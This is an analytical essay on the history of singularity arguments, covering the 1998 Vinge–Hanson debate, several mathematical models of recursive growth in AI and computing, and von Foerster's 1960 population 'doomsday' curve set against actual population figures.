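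By 1998 people had discussed this idea in thousands of conversations. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson complained that people covered so many topics that they rarely examined any one for long. He invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's version, and thirteen did. Good was invited but did not comment. Vinge answered each comment, and from 6 to 20 September anyone could join the discussion on the Extropians email list, a meeting place for people who hoped to overcome human limits through technology. A selection of fifteen posts is available (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998), and Brin, Broderick and colleagues (2013) republished eight of the original comments in *The Transhumanist Reader*.

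### A higher level or a higher growth rate

The table illustrates Hanson's point that a one-time gain in intelligence raises output only once. In it, a world economy starts at 100 and would grow by 5% a year without the gain.

| Years from now | Growth stays at 5% | Output jumps by half, growth stays at 5% | No jump, growth rises to 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100 | 150 | 100 |
| 10 | 163 | 244 | 259 |
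| 30 | 432 | 648 | 1,745 |
| 50 | 1,147 | 1,720 | 11,739 |

The jump puts the economy permanently about eight years ahead of where it would have been. The higher growth rate produces a smaller economy at first but overtakes the jump in the ninth year. After fifty years, the economy is nearly seven times as large as it would be with the jump.

Economists often find that people confuse a one-time jump with a lasting rise in the growth rate, and Hanson was right to insist on the distinction. But his argument doesn't establish how large the jump will be. A tenfold jump equals 47 years of growth at 5%. If it happened within a single year, people living through it would hardly care that growth later returned to normal.

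The argument also doesn't cover a series of jumps. If output jumped by half every ten years on top of the usual 5% growth, the average growth rate would be more than 9%. With a jump every five years it would be nearly 14%, and if the intervals kept shrinking, growth would be faster than exponential. Vinge was claiming a series with shrinking intervals, since he expected each generation of minds to create the next one sooner. Whether the jumps would keep coming depends on the premise missing from Good's argument, which Vinge had not supplied either.

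Hanson's other argument, that feedback through a larger economy has been at work for millennia, does apply to repeated gains. But in making it he concedes a good deal, because history does show acceleration. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (June 1998), Hanson described two modes of economic growth. In the slow mode, people's preference for having things now rather than later limits how much they invest. In the fast mode, only the world's total wealth limits investment. He thought that, on historical trends, the world might switch to the fast mode around 2150. He and Vinge therefore both took explosive growth seriously, but Vinge expected it by 2030.

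The appeal to millennia of feedback also depends on the loop continuing to work as it has. Until now, a richer economy could support more inventors and give them better tools and schooling, but it couldn't build a better brain. If it could build one, the same increase in wealth might speed up invention much more than before. Hanson could reply that writing, schools and computers had already improved people's thinking a great deal without an explosion. We can't tell from history alone whether better brains would be like those earlier improvements or have a much larger effect.

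In the open discussion, Hanson made timing the central issue. In *Singularity - Clarifying Timing Claims*, Hanson (1998) wrote that most thoughtful people would accept that almost anything might happen in the next billion years, whereas Vinge expected such changes within a few years of the first superhuman AI. Hanson read the analogy with natural selection as a claim that progress speeds up when the processors behind it do. He objected that progress had accelerated enormously over the past hundred thousand years, until about a century ago, although human brains ran no faster. He added that computers had become vastly faster over the past century without much change in the rate of progress.

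In a reply included in the selected posts, the programmer Hal Finney suggested a threshold. Computers in 1998 had a tiny share of the world's thinking power, but if trends continued they would have most of it within a few decades. If they also had problem-solving methods as good as people's, the world's ability to solve problems might then grow as fast as its computing power. Hanson granted this for the sake of argument, but replied that the doubling time would still be perhaps two years, and he wasn't sure this was fast enough to be what Vinge had in mind.

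An economy that doubles every two years grows 32-fold in a decade. That is about seven times as fast as the growth the world is used to, and it would worry most governments, even though Hanson offered the figure as a difficulty for Vinge.

### What might slow superhuman minds down

Max More, a philosopher and a founder of the extropian movement, expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". He had no doubt that people would build human-level AI, but he questioned two later steps, one of which was the step from human-level to superhuman intelligence. He pointed out that cognitive scientists already had human-level intelligence and had not yet made anybody much smarter. He argued that thinking faster would not help enough without fundamentally better ideas about intelligence, and that large improvements might take years, decades or even centuries.

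The debate also concerned the step from superhuman intelligence to a transformed world. More argued that a superintelligence would still have to run experiments and wait for the results. It would need money and the cooperation of others, and would mostly have to work at the pace of slower organisations. Businesses had used computers for decades before their productivity visibly improved, because they first had to reorganise their work.

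Suppose a research project takes three months of thinking and nine months of experiments. A mind that thinks a thousand times as fast as a person finishes the thinking in about two hours, but the project still takes nine months. To finish sooner, it would have to choose its experiments well enough to need fewer of them, which takes better judgement rather than more speed. Vinge's essay had made a similar distinction between weak superhumanity, which is human thought at high speed, and strong superhumanity, which is better thought. He suggested that a dog's mind run at high speed for a thousand years might never arrive at a human insight. More's argument works well against the weak kind but is less convincing against the strong kind, because nobody knows how many experiments a much better scientist could do without.

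More also allowed that much depends on how many superintelligences there are. He pictured one or a few in an economy of people and human organisations. If companies could make as many copies as their computers could run, some organisations might consist almost entirely of superintelligences. The slowness of human institutions would then matter less, though factories and laboratories would still take time to build.

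The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford argued that "every singularity can be made non-singular by a simple resistive term", giving glitches and failures of power or support as examples. Mathematically, only some resistive terms have this effect. Without resistance, growth with p = 2 and a first doubling of one year reaches infinity after 2 years. The effect of resistance can be tested by adding a term that cancels half of the growth at the start.

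- If the resistance rises in proportion to A, the formula still reaches infinity, after about 2.8 years.
- If it rises with A², the date moves to 4 years.
- If it rises with A³, growth stops when A has doubled.

Unless the resistance grows faster than the feedback, it only delays the singularity. Glitches and power failures might well increase in proportion to the system's size, which would make them the weakest of the three. A shortage of some material might grow much faster. Vinge replied that it would be interesting to see what form the resistance took, and that some barriers that look immovable may be our own misconceptions. He also expected superhuman minds to build their own infrastructure soon and depend little on the people left behind. He did not estimate how long that would take.

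Alexander Chislenko, an AI researcher, distrusted the growth curves. People first plotted world population, which followed a hyperbola until it slowed, then turned to energy use, expansion into space, and finally computer memory and speed. He thought that at each point they paid most attention to the quantity that was about to peak. He recalled working out with his son how soon the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if his height kept doubling every five years. He also argued that if programmers could already model the intelligence of a small insect, they would get "a lot of very fast insects" from a millionfold improvement in hardware without better design methods.

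This is a good reason to distrust an extrapolation without a mechanism, but it doesn't show that a particular quantity is about to peak. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling for at least another two decades. Vinge agreed that people tend to follow the hottest trend, but he thought computing power deserved special attention because, unlike growth in children's height, it plausibly leads to superhuman intelligence.

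Vinge himself suggested another brake in his reply to More. Under what he called "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", the best achievable software improves only with the logarithm of the hardware. Exponential progress in hardware would then give only linear progress in software, much as in the survey that Thorstad cites. Vinge did not claim that his law was true, and he admitted that he hadn't said how to measure software's effectiveness.

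He proposed a way to tell in advance. If programmers kept designing large systems piece by piece, he would bet on the Counterpoint, because the systems would collapse under their own complexity. If they turned to less predictable methods that resembled biology, he would expect a singularity. The strongest AI systems today fit the second case, since they are neural networks, which engineers train rather than write line by line. Training helps with the problem of complexity, but it leaves open how much each improvement contributes to the next.

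### Can one group get far ahead?

Sandberg's comment was more about the gaps between groups than about the overall speed of progress. Since technology builds on technology, those who start ahead can use their lead to extend it, and exponential growth would make the differences grow exponentially. But technology also spreads through trade, publications and imitation. Swedes used to call the mobile phone a *yuppienalle*, a yuppie's teddy bear, because in the 1980s almost nobody but the rich had one. By 1998 a large part of the population owned one, and it was no longer a status symbol.

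Advanced projects also need specialists from many fields, so a small group would find it hard to pull ahead in everything. Sandberg guessed that the smallest group able to keep developing technology indefinitely is between the population of a small nation and the entire world economy in size. He doubted that superintelligence would give its first owner control over everyone else, since the United States was the first to build nuclear weapons and could not stop others from building them too.

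How much protection this gives depends on growth rates, and Sandberg himself said that one must compare how fast technologies spread with how fast new ones appear. If a group is always exactly one year behind the leader, the leader is only about 5% ahead when capabilities double every 15 years, but twice as capable when they double every year and about 4,000 times as capable when they double every month. Diffusion fast enough for an ordinary economy might therefore be much too slow during a steep exponential, even without a mathematical singularity. Sandberg noted that better intelligence might also speed up diffusion, and he didn't think it was obvious which effect would be larger.

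### Feedback that changes its own equation

Yudkowsky disagreed with nearly all of this. He divided the singularity into two stages. In the first, which could last a generation, technology slowly improves intelligence and intelligence improves technology. In the second, which he thought might take a fraction of a second, an AI program rewrites itself. He described this as "positive feedback rewriting the equation describing the feedback".

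In a post of 18 September he explained why he would not argue from economic history. Many sceptics agreed that the world would be unrecognisable in a million years, but they expected it to change at a speed that fitted their picture of "the human progress curve". He argued that this curve was based on the work of minds that stayed the same. Once technology can enhance intelligence, the speed of progress depends on how far progress has already gone, so the curve no longer applies.

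The formula dA/dt = kA^p makes this precise. Suppose that progress has been exponential, with p = 1, and that k depends on the quality of the minds doing the work. If k rises in proportion to A, then kA becomes a multiple of A², and p effectively rises from 1 to 2. This gives Yudkowsky a good answer to Hanson's argument about millennia of feedback, because we can infer little about a loop that raises k from one that left it nearly unchanged.

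But he gave no reason to think that k would rise so much. If it rose by only 7% each time A doubled, p would be 1.1, and growth would look nearly exponential for a long time. If problems got harder faster than minds improved, k would fall. Yudkowsky said that anybody who studies positive feedback, from evolutionary biologists to people who market competing technical standards, would confirm that it vastly speeds things up and drives them to extremes. Biologists do attribute the peacock's tail to runaway sexual selection, but they also know that the tail stopped growing.

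Damien Sullivan, another of the thirteen commentators, doubted that minds had stayed the same even in the past. Engineers had used paper to extend their memory and then computers to test their designs, and each generation of chips helped them design the next. He thought a further step along this path was likely, but saw no reason why it should be "explosive, as opposed to exponential". In another post he suggested that companies are already superhuman intelligences, since they build things, such as the Boeing 747, that he had heard no single person fully understands. He wrote that human beings might one day dissolve into a common pool of thinking abilities while an economist noticed only a modest rise in GNP.

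Yudkowsky's confidence rested partly on a belief about his own abilities that nobody else on the list could check. He believed that with a computer as powerful as a human brain and a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, he could create a transhuman intelligence within five years, and that the singularity would follow between an hour and a year later. Vinge wrote that he felt a strong emotional pull towards Yudkowsky's position and distrusted it for that reason. Yudkowsky had argued that the singularity would be good and that it was close to inevitable, and Vinge observed that many of the most persuasive ideologies had combined these two claims, whether or not they were true.

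### Three claims under one name

Bostrom pointed out that writers were using "singularity" for at least three things: extremely fast technological change (verticality), the creation of minds smarter than people (superintelligence), and a future about which we can know almost nothing (unpredictability). Vinge seemed to believe in all three, but it was unclear whether all were part of his definition. Bostrom asked whether, if the first two came true and the third did not, there would have been no singularity or one whose nature Vinge had misunderstood.

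A year earlier, in *Re: Black Goo*, Bostrom (1997) had objected to defining the singularity as the point beyond which prediction is meaningless. By that definition, if he could make one meaningful prediction, the singularity would not occur for him, even if change accelerated immensely and feedback cycles became very short. In the 1998 comment, he added that if we could know nothing about the world after the singularity, we would have no reason to try to make it go well. He thought we could know something, for example by asking what values a superintelligence's creators would give it.

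The strength of positive feedback matters mainly for verticality. A superintelligence could appear and then find its own design very hard to improve, and technology could advance very quickly without a superintelligence. Bostrom thought nanotechnology, the manufacture of things molecule by molecule, might bring such rapid progress, but he did not expect it to produce a singularity because people would still need years to design complex machines. Vinge agreed about nanotechnology. He called verticality "a plausible side effect" of superintelligence and said he did not mean that anything would become infinite.

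He also gave ground on unpredictability, which more commentators had attacked than any other point. In the essay he had compared people facing superhuman minds to animals facing people. Hanson replied that a goldfish can't understand us because it can't think abstractly at all, whereas people can, and already know a lot about minds in general. Vinge still had an intuition that superhuman minds would be unknowable, but he was prepared to defend only the claim that superhuman intelligence looked plausible if technical progress continued, and that it would make progress "qualitatively less understandable" than before.

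### Vinge's bets and Hanson's complaint

Vinge (1998) wrote to the list on 16 September, in *Singularity: Vinge responds*, repeating these two points and setting out three possibilities: no singularity, a "hard" (very abrupt) takeoff, or a "soft" one. He then ranked some scenarios by likelihood, while calling it foolish to bet. The most likely was a very hard takeoff in a system of many small, interconnected computers. The second was no singularity, because people never learn to manage complex software. Two gentler routes tied for third. People might gradually amplify their own intelligence with computers, or humanity and its machines might slowly merge into a kind of global organism. The two outcomes he thought most likely were the most extreme on his list, which suggests that his general claim settled little about speed.

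Hanson gave up the same day. His reply, also in the selected posts, began "O.K. Uncle." He had assumed that Vinge had a specific concept and an analysis to go with it. Now it seemed to Hanson that by "singularity" Vinge meant only that big changes would come when superhuman minds did. According to Hanson, Vinge had dramatic opinions about how soon this would happen and how fast the changes would be, but would not elaborate on or defend them.

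This was a little harsh, since Vinge had given his analogy with natural selection as a reason to expect rapid progress. But he never said how much progress would accelerate if minds became, say, ten times as fast, though Hanson had asked for something similar on 7 September. Without such a figure, nobody could work out whether Vinge's feedback loop would be slow, exponential or explosive.

On 11 September, Hanson had quoted Yudkowsky's view that the participants needed a specific model with assumptions they could challenge, and that Vinge's ideas were too abstract to provide one. Someone, almost certainly Yudkowsky, replied to Hanson, rejecting any focus on Vinge's opinions and saying he was asking about "Earth's Singularity". Hanson had chosen Vinge's version to avoid a subject that meant something different to each person.

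In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson later predicted a break more dramatic than the agricultural and industrial revolutions, and named human-level machine intelligence as a technology that could cause it.

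## Computers that help to design faster computers

Hanson wanted to know how much progress would speed up if minds ran faster. Computer hardware is a good place to look for an answer because people have measured its progress for decades. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of components on the most economical chip was growing by "roughly a factor of two per year", as quoted in the encyclopedia article *Moore's Law*. The doubling time later lengthened to about two years. People also use the term "Moore's law" for related trends, such as growth in processor speed or in the computing power that a dollar buys. Processor speed doubled every eighteen months, according to *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, which amounts to about a 100-fold increase in ten years.

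Engineers already use software to lay out a new chip and simulate it before a factory makes it, so better computers help them design better ones. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, from 2008, Yudkowsky proposed testing how strong this feedback is by changing the engineers' computers and seeing how the pace of progress changes. He guessed that if Intel's engineers had to use machines from 1998, the doubling time in Moore's law might only rise from eighteen months to nineteen. If they received machines from 2018 in sealed boxes, it might only fall to seventeen.

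A reader objected that nobody could simulate a modern chip on 1998 hardware. Yudkowsky replied that Intel would link many old machines together and spend somewhat more, though he conceded that simulating the physics of new chip technologies might be a real problem. He acknowledged that he didn't work at Intel. But if his guess is about right, a hundredfold change in computers alters the pace by about 6%, which corresponds to a growth exponent p of roughly 1.01, so the feedback is positive but the growth is, for practical purposes, exponential.

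### Two years, one year, six months

Yudkowsky's own scenario needs a much stronger loop. In November 1996, Hanson had written on the Extropians list that getting smarter might become so difficult that smarter beings would take longer over each step. Yudkowsky answered that nobody needs extra smartness if computers do the research on computers. Computer power doubles every two years, so with machine researchers it would double every two *subjective* years, meaning two years as the researchers experience them. Two days later Yudkowsky (1996), in *Sites*, announced a web essay called "Staring into the Singularity", which became the best-known home of the argument. A version that Hanson quoted in 1998 has computers reaching human level around 2035. After that it goes like this:

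1. Machine researchers who think as fast as people take two years to double the speed of computers.
2. They move to the new computers and think twice as fast, so the next two years of work take one year.
3. The doubling after that takes six months, the next three months, and so on.

The total is 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …, which never passes four years. In the growth formula from the first section, p is 2. Moore's law by itself makes speed grow in proportion to speed for each year of work, and the researchers now also get through years of work in proportion to speed. Multiplying the two gives A². (If the researchers moved to faster chips continuously instead of waiting for each doubling, the formula would reach infinity after about 2.9 years.)

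Yudkowsky was wrong to claim that this loop would outrun any task "no matter *how* it scales up". If each doubling took three times as much work as the one before, the doublings would last 2 years, 3 years, 4.5 years and so on, and progress would slow down. Hanson replied the next day that computer power isn't the same as smartness, and that Yudkowsky had not shown that computer power would double every two subjective years. Eugene Leitl, another member of the list, denied that it was still doubling even every two calendar years, complaining that memory bandwidth, the rate at which a processor can fetch data, was hardly rising.

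Yudkowsky's 2008 essay replaces the machine researchers with uploads, which shows more clearly that the scenario needs the engineers who design the chips to run on them. Chips from six doublings ahead would speed up these engineers' progress 64-fold but would help living engineers very little. Yudkowsky also imagined that chips stop improving in 2020 and start again in 2030. If the uploads had begun at human speed in 2008, with a doubling every eighteen months of their own time, they would be running 256 times as fast when they reached the stall, and their ten years without progress would last two weeks for people outside.

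To get this result, Yudkowsky also had to assume that robots and sensors speed up along with the chips. This is a large assumption because making chips takes factories as well as thought. Suppose that building and testing the chips always takes three months of each doubling, and that only the remaining time, initially 21 months, halves with each doubling. The doublings then take 24 months, 13.5, 8.25 and so on, approaching three months instead of zero, so there is no mathematical singularity. Hall could fairly say that growth ends up exponential, but computers would eventually be getting 16 times faster every year. Ten doublings would take six years, compared with four in Yudkowsky's scenario and twenty under ordinary Moore's law.

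Yudkowsky said the 2008 version was not "the tiniest bit realistic", partly because it makes minds faster without making them better. In the comments, Hanson called the model extremely stark and said it left out things that even the simplest standard growth models usually include.

### Three other models of the same loop

Eleven years before Yudkowsky's post, Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, had already reached infinity by a similar route. Ray Solomonoff was a physicist by training who had worked on machine learning since the 1950s. His model starts when a machine with roughly human problem-solving ability exists and enough copies of it would match the whole community of computer scientists. He made two assumptions:

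- People spend a fixed sum each year on AI computers, which join the research community. The cheaper computing is, the faster the community grows.
- The price of computing falls at a rate proportional to the size of the community. At its original size, the price halves every four years. At twice the size, it halves every two.

If c is the size of the community, with 1 as its size at the start, these assumptions combine into

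dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

where A is about 0.173 and R is the yearly spending, measured by how much of the original community it could buy at the starting price. Once c is large, the c² term dominates, so the exponent is 2 again. Solomonoff calculated that c becomes infinite after 4.62 years if R is 1, after 11.11 years if R is 0.1, and after 21.51 years if R is 0.01. A hundredfold cut in spending therefore delays the date less than fivefold, because falling prices soon matter more than the budget.

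He preferred the middle case. He guessed that 10,000 brain-sized machines, which would have cost $100 billion in 1985, would cost $100 million forty years later, and he supposed that people would spend $10 million a year on them. He took the infinity as a sign that the equations stop being valid, but he thought it "very likely" that the community would grow at least 100-fold within the 11 years.

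In the equation, the forecast depends heavily on the last few weeks before the date of infinity. The community takes about 5.3 years to double and 9.8 years to grow tenfold, and it reaches 100 times its original size only about six weeks before that date. If the equation stopped working a year before the date, the community would have grown about 11-fold, still a very large change in a decade but far less than he forecast. Solomonoff acknowledged that the weak point was the reliance on technologies not yet discovered. Computing had kept getting cheaper only because radically new technologies had replaced one another, from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits, and he had only "a faith based on performance of the past" that more would follow.

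In an afterthought he added a reason to expect faster growth. Two scientists working apart do about twice the work of one, but the parts of a single large machine could share all their information in full detail. He therefore thought that a machine n times as large would do much more than n times as much science. He offered no measurements to support this, and the usual worry is the opposite, that researchers who work side by side duplicate one another's efforts.

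Sandberg describes a model that the roboticist Hans Moravec based on Vinge's essay. Moravec assumed that each addition to the world's knowledge multiplies the speed of computers by the same factor. If a fixed number of people add knowledge at a steady rate, computer speed grows exponentially, as in ordinary Moore's law. If computers add the knowledge, at a rate proportional to their speed, then speed grows with p = 2 and becomes infinite. When people and computers both contribute, growth looks like ordinary Moore's law until the computers are doing a comparable share of the work, and then it explodes, with no warning in the earlier data.

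Moravec then decided that his first assumption was far too optimistic and tried weaker ones, several of which still led to a mathematical singularity. If knowledge grows in proportion to itself times its logarithm, as in Ord's example, it never becomes infinite, but it does so in a finite time if the logarithm is squared.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil is probably the best-known advocate of the singularity, yet the growth formula he settled on has no mathematical singularity. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, an appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) assumed that computer power is proportional to knowledge and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computer power, which gives exponential growth. He then let the money and other resources spent on computing grow exponentially too. This makes the growth rate itself rise exponentially, which he called double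 exponential growth. It fitted his data, in which computer power doubled every three years early in the twentieth century, every two years in the middle, and every year by the time he wrote.

Kurzweil also wrote down formulas that do reach infinity. He called the assumption of simple proportion conservative, because innovations multiply one another's effects, so that a better circuit and a better algorithm each improve a computer by some factor. He then considered a formula in which the growth of knowledge speeds up exponentially as knowledge accumulates, as in Moravec's first model, and noted that it reaches infinity at a finite date. So does any formula in which knowledge grows in proportion to its own level raised to a fixed power above 1. He preferred the double exponential because it matched past trends and because he found it hard to imagine infinite knowledge in a world with finite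 matter and energy. Sandberg's reply to the economists, that a formula can hold for decades before it fails, also applies to this second reason. Sandberg also objects that Kurzweil lets resources grow at a fixed rate, whatever happens to knowledge. If more knowledge brought in more resources, the model would reach infinity in a finite time.

### What Hanson asked in 1998

By September 1998, Yudkowsky seemed to Hanson to be the only participant in the Vinge debate willing to defend explosive economic growth. On September 17, Hanson asked him which existing kinds of growth he would accept as a guide, and listed advances in computer hardware among the candidates. Hanson made the choice himself the next day, when he quoted the passage from "Staring into the Singularity" as the closest thing he had seen to a coherent argument and tested it against history.

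He couldn't tell whether Yudkowsky meant that hardware improves in proportion to all human thinking or only to the thinking that goes into hardware research. He thought neither fitted the past. Humanity grew for a very long time while computers did not improve at all, and it had tripled since 1930 without a matching fall in the doubling time. The number of hardware researchers had also grown over half a century without a proportional fall in doubling times. He didn't think that doubling the number of researchers next year would halve the doubling time either. Kurzweil's figures later suggested that the doubling time had fallen to about a third of its original length over the century, but they don't show that adding researchers caused the fall.

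In a reply included among the posts by Finney and colleagues, Yudkowsky said he had meant the scenario to illustrate positive feedback. He did not consider it plausible, because nothing justified assuming an endless series of eighteen-month doublings or AI systems with exactly human abilities. He called it a "least-case argument" that left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and, above all, improvements in the quality of thought, each of which he expected to speed up progress.

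With this reply, Yudkowsky gives up the only part of his case that had numbers. Hanson had already complained that he couldn't tell how improvements in quality were supposed to scale, and Yudkowsky did not explain. *Singularity Analysis* (Yudkowsky, 1998), a longer essay from the same year, does describe a feedback loop that works by improving the quality of an AI program's code. In that loop, hardware improves more slowly, over months, until the AI is intelligent enough to advance the technology itself. The essay's account of the loop does not use the halving of two years to one and then to six months.

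However, Hanson's evidence was about adding researchers, whereas the scenario makes them faster. Twice as many researchers may get in each other's way or repeat each other's work, but one who thinks and works twice as fast finishes in half the time, provided that everything else the work requires also speeds up. No industry has had researchers whose speed doubled every two years, so the history of hardware provides no direct test of the scenario.

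Sullivan, who had already argued that paper and computers extend the mind, replied to Hanson's post before Yudkowsky did. He doubted that engineers could build current chips without the previous ones, at least within two years. He also thought it misleading to compare all the world's computers with all the world's brains, since most human thought goes into other activities, such as seeing, talking and handling office politics. He wanted to compare the thought an Intel engineer can give to a chip with the computing power on the engineer's desk.

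Sullivan's description of engineering suggests a reason why the next step should be explosive, although he saw none. In his description, an engineer thinks up designs, evaluates them and remembers the results. Paper took over much of the remembering, and computers took over much of the evaluating. Suppose that each of the three tasks once took a third of the engineer's time. Making two of them instant triples the engineer's productivity, but faster computers then add nothing, because a person still has to think up the designs. If computers also think up the designs, and do it faster with each generation, this limit disappears. That step would then have a much larger effect than the earlier ones, unless the factory or some other slow step becomes the bottleneck.

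### The research behind Moore's law

Hanson asked in his post whether anyone had figures on the number of people in hardware research. The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb published an estimate in 2020, in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They divided chip companies' total research spending by the wages of skilled workers to get a rough number of researchers. That number rose 18-fold while Moore's law kept its pace, which is the basis for the 18-fold fall in productivity that Thorstad cites.

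Hanson was therefore right that the pace had not risen with the number of researchers. This has two possible explanations, with opposite consequences for the scenario. One is that extra research did speed up progress, but the work became harder at the same rate. By the earlier arithmetic, each doubling would then have taken about 15% more research than the last. Machine researchers whose speed doubled each time would easily make up for that. Their doublings would take 2 years, 1.15 years, 0.66 years and so on, for a total of about 4.7 years instead of 4.

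The other explanation is that extra research made little difference because something else determined the pace, perhaps the time needed to build a factory and get a new process working, or a schedule that chip makers and their suppliers had agreed on. In that case, faster thinking would have made little difference either. We can't tell from the total number of researchers which explanation is right, and both may be partly true. It would be more useful to know what happened to the pace when one company sharply raised or cut its research while the others did not.

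AI systems now help design chips, mostly at particular steps. Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google reported in *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (2021) that their program could arrange the main blocks of a chip in under six hours, a task that takes engineers months. They wrote that its layouts were as good as human ones or better, and that Google had used the method for its own AI chips. Other researchers who tried to reproduce the work found that older methods often did as well or better, and the Google team replied that the critics had not trained the program properly. In 2025, Google DeepMind announced that AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models propose and test changes to computer code, had removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit for an upcoming chip. Google's engineers accepted the change, but their ordinary design software independently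 found the same saving at a later stage.

In both cases AI improved the hardware that AI runs on, but neither shows that new generations of chips arrive sooner. If arranging the blocks takes three months of a two-year project, automating that step shortens the project by at most an eighth.

### Hall's 30,000 AI researchers

In the Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 3*, Hall (2009) estimated how fast self-improvement could go if AI systems did all of the research. He began with one human-level AI trying to improve itself alone. He estimated that about 30,000 people in the United States work in fields related to cognitive science, and assumed that together they improve AI at the rate of Moore's law. One more mind of the same ability would add almost nothing. The AI would do much better to work as an accountant and spend its salary on new hardware. Even if it learned to make chips, Intel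 would be improving too, so the AI would always be better off buying them.

This is a good argument that a machine working alone would not outpace the rest of the world, but it doesn't weaken the feedback, which now passes through the whole industry. Hall accepted this. He expected that once human-level AI was cheaper than human labour, the number of minds working on AI and hardware would grow at the rate of Moore's law, which would speed up progress.

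Hall then imagined that all 30,000 researchers resign and are replaced by 30,000 AI copies, with the researchers' salaries paying for the computers. As hardware gets cheaper, the same money pays for more copies each year. Better software, which he assumed improves about as fast as hardware, lets each computer do more work. After two years, the AIs do the work of 11 people for each original researcher, and after ten years they amount to about 5 billion human equivalents. Hall called this an upper bound and put the growth rate at about 300% a year.

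Growth of 300% a year is inconsistent with a workforce of 5 billion after ten years. At that rate the workforce would quadruple every year, rising from 30,000 to 31 billion. Reaching 5 billion requires it to multiply by about 3.3 each year, or grow by roughly 230%, which also fits the 11-fold rise after two years. Either rate would require hardware to improve faster than the usual Moore's law. If hardware and software each doubled every eighteen months, the workforce would reach about 310 million in ten years.

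A more serious problem is that Hall keeps the growth rate constant. In his calculation, 5 billion researchers produce the same rate of improvement after ten years as 30,000 did at the start. He had just said that more minds would increase the rate of progress, but he left this effect out, so the exponential comes from his assumption of a constant rate and not from the feedback. The table shows how long the workforce takes to reach 5 billion when the effect is included at different strengths, starting from the growth rate that his figures imply.

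| Each time the AI workforce doubles, its growth rate | Growth exponent p | Time from 30,000 to 5 billion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| falls by 7% | 0.9 | 19 years |
| stays the same (Hall) | 1 | 10 years |
| rises by 7% | 1.1 | 5.8 years |
| rises by 41% | 1.5 | 20 months |
| doubles | 2 | 10 months |

In the last row, the researchers improve AI in proportion to their number, which is how Hall calculated a single AI's contribution. Mathematically, growth would then reach infinity after ten months. Hall's upper bound therefore holds only if extra researchers never speed anything up.

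Moore's law gives only limited support to Hall's constant rate. Chips kept improving at the same pace while the number of researchers rose 18-fold, with each doubling taking about 15% more research than the last. Hall's AI workforce grows about 160,000-fold, in 17 doublings, so for the pace to stay constant, each doubling would have to take twice as much research as the last. Half of the growth in his model also comes from software, where the returns to research may be quite different from those in hardware.

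In the same essay, he gave better reasons for expecting slower growth. Most technologies improve along an S-shaped curve, and finding a new approach takes time. Processors, memory, disks and communications improve at different rates, so the slowest limits the rest, as Leitl had complained in 1996. These are reasons to think the growth rate would eventually stop rising, but not that it would stop at 230% a year. If a bottleneck did hold it there, the AI workforce would still double every seven months.

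## World population and the world economy

Chip-making is part of a much older and wider feedback loop, the one sceptics appeal to most. People have ideas, such as a better plough or a drier way to store grain. These ideas raise output, the extra output feeds more people, and those people have more ideas. According to *A note on historical economic growth*, a post on the blog Cold Takes, the last few thousand years are a reasonable but ambiguous fit with the accelerating growth this loop would produce.

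The loop can make growth faster than exponential because people can share ideas without using them up. A village that grows from one thousand people to two thousand needs twice as much grain, but it doesn't have to discover again that beans restore the soil. Suppose everyone has the same small chance of having a useful idea each year, and each idea raises the number of people the land can feed by the same percentage. Twice as many people then have twice as many ideas a year, so the percentage growth rate doubles and the number of people added each year quadruples, which means p is 2 in the growth formula. The economist Michael Kremer built a well-known model on this mechanism in 1993. An engineering department had already fitted nearly the same curve without using any economics.

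### The curve that reached infinity in 2026

In November 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois published a paper in *Science* called "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". Animals in a crowded space mostly compete, so biologists usually assume that growth slows as numbers rise. The three engineers suggested that people are different because they can talk to one another and form coalitions, which might make a larger population better at keeping its members alive. They let the growth rate rise with population and fitted the result to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958. The fit gave

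N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t is the date in years. The growth exponent is 2.01, and each doubling takes about half the time that remains. The formula reaches infinity when t is 2026.87, with a margin of five and a half years either way. As Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, points out, the exact day was a joke, since 13 November was von Foerster's birthday.

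| Middle of year | The 1960 formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 11 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 29 | 7.9 |
| 2026 | 480 | 8.3 |

For thirty years the world's population was larger than von Foerster's formula predicted. The historian Alan MacEachern, quoted in UA.News' *November 13 marked the date of humanity's collapse predicted by von Foerster* (2026), notes that the formula did better than most demographers' forecasts in the 1970s and 1980s, and that population began to lag behind it from about 1993. On the predicted date, November 13, 2026, the world had about 8.3 billion people. The population was growing by 0.83% a year, according to the UN projections in StatisticsTimes' *World population* (2026). At that rate it would take 84 years to double.

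### Richer people had fewer children

The growth rate of world population peaked in the early 1960s, within a few years of the paper. For most of history, a larger harvest had meant that more children survived. Then, in one country after another, as people became richer and better educated, they chose to have fewer children. Women had about five children each on average in 1950, according to the IMF's *The Debate over Falling Fertility* (2025). The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) gives an average of 3.31 for 1990 and 2.25 now. A population needs about 2.1 children per woman to replace itself in the long run.

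The world's population is still growing because many young people are reaching childbearing age and people are living longer. The UN expects it to peak at 10.3 billion in 2084, but the peak may come sooner. The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick, in a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), think that humanity is probably already below replacement fertility. They fitted trends for 236 countries and found that 219 of the country-specific trends pointed downwards and none levelled off. They think no standard explanation accounts for this pattern, and conjecture that modern life makes it harder to have a third child and easier to have none.

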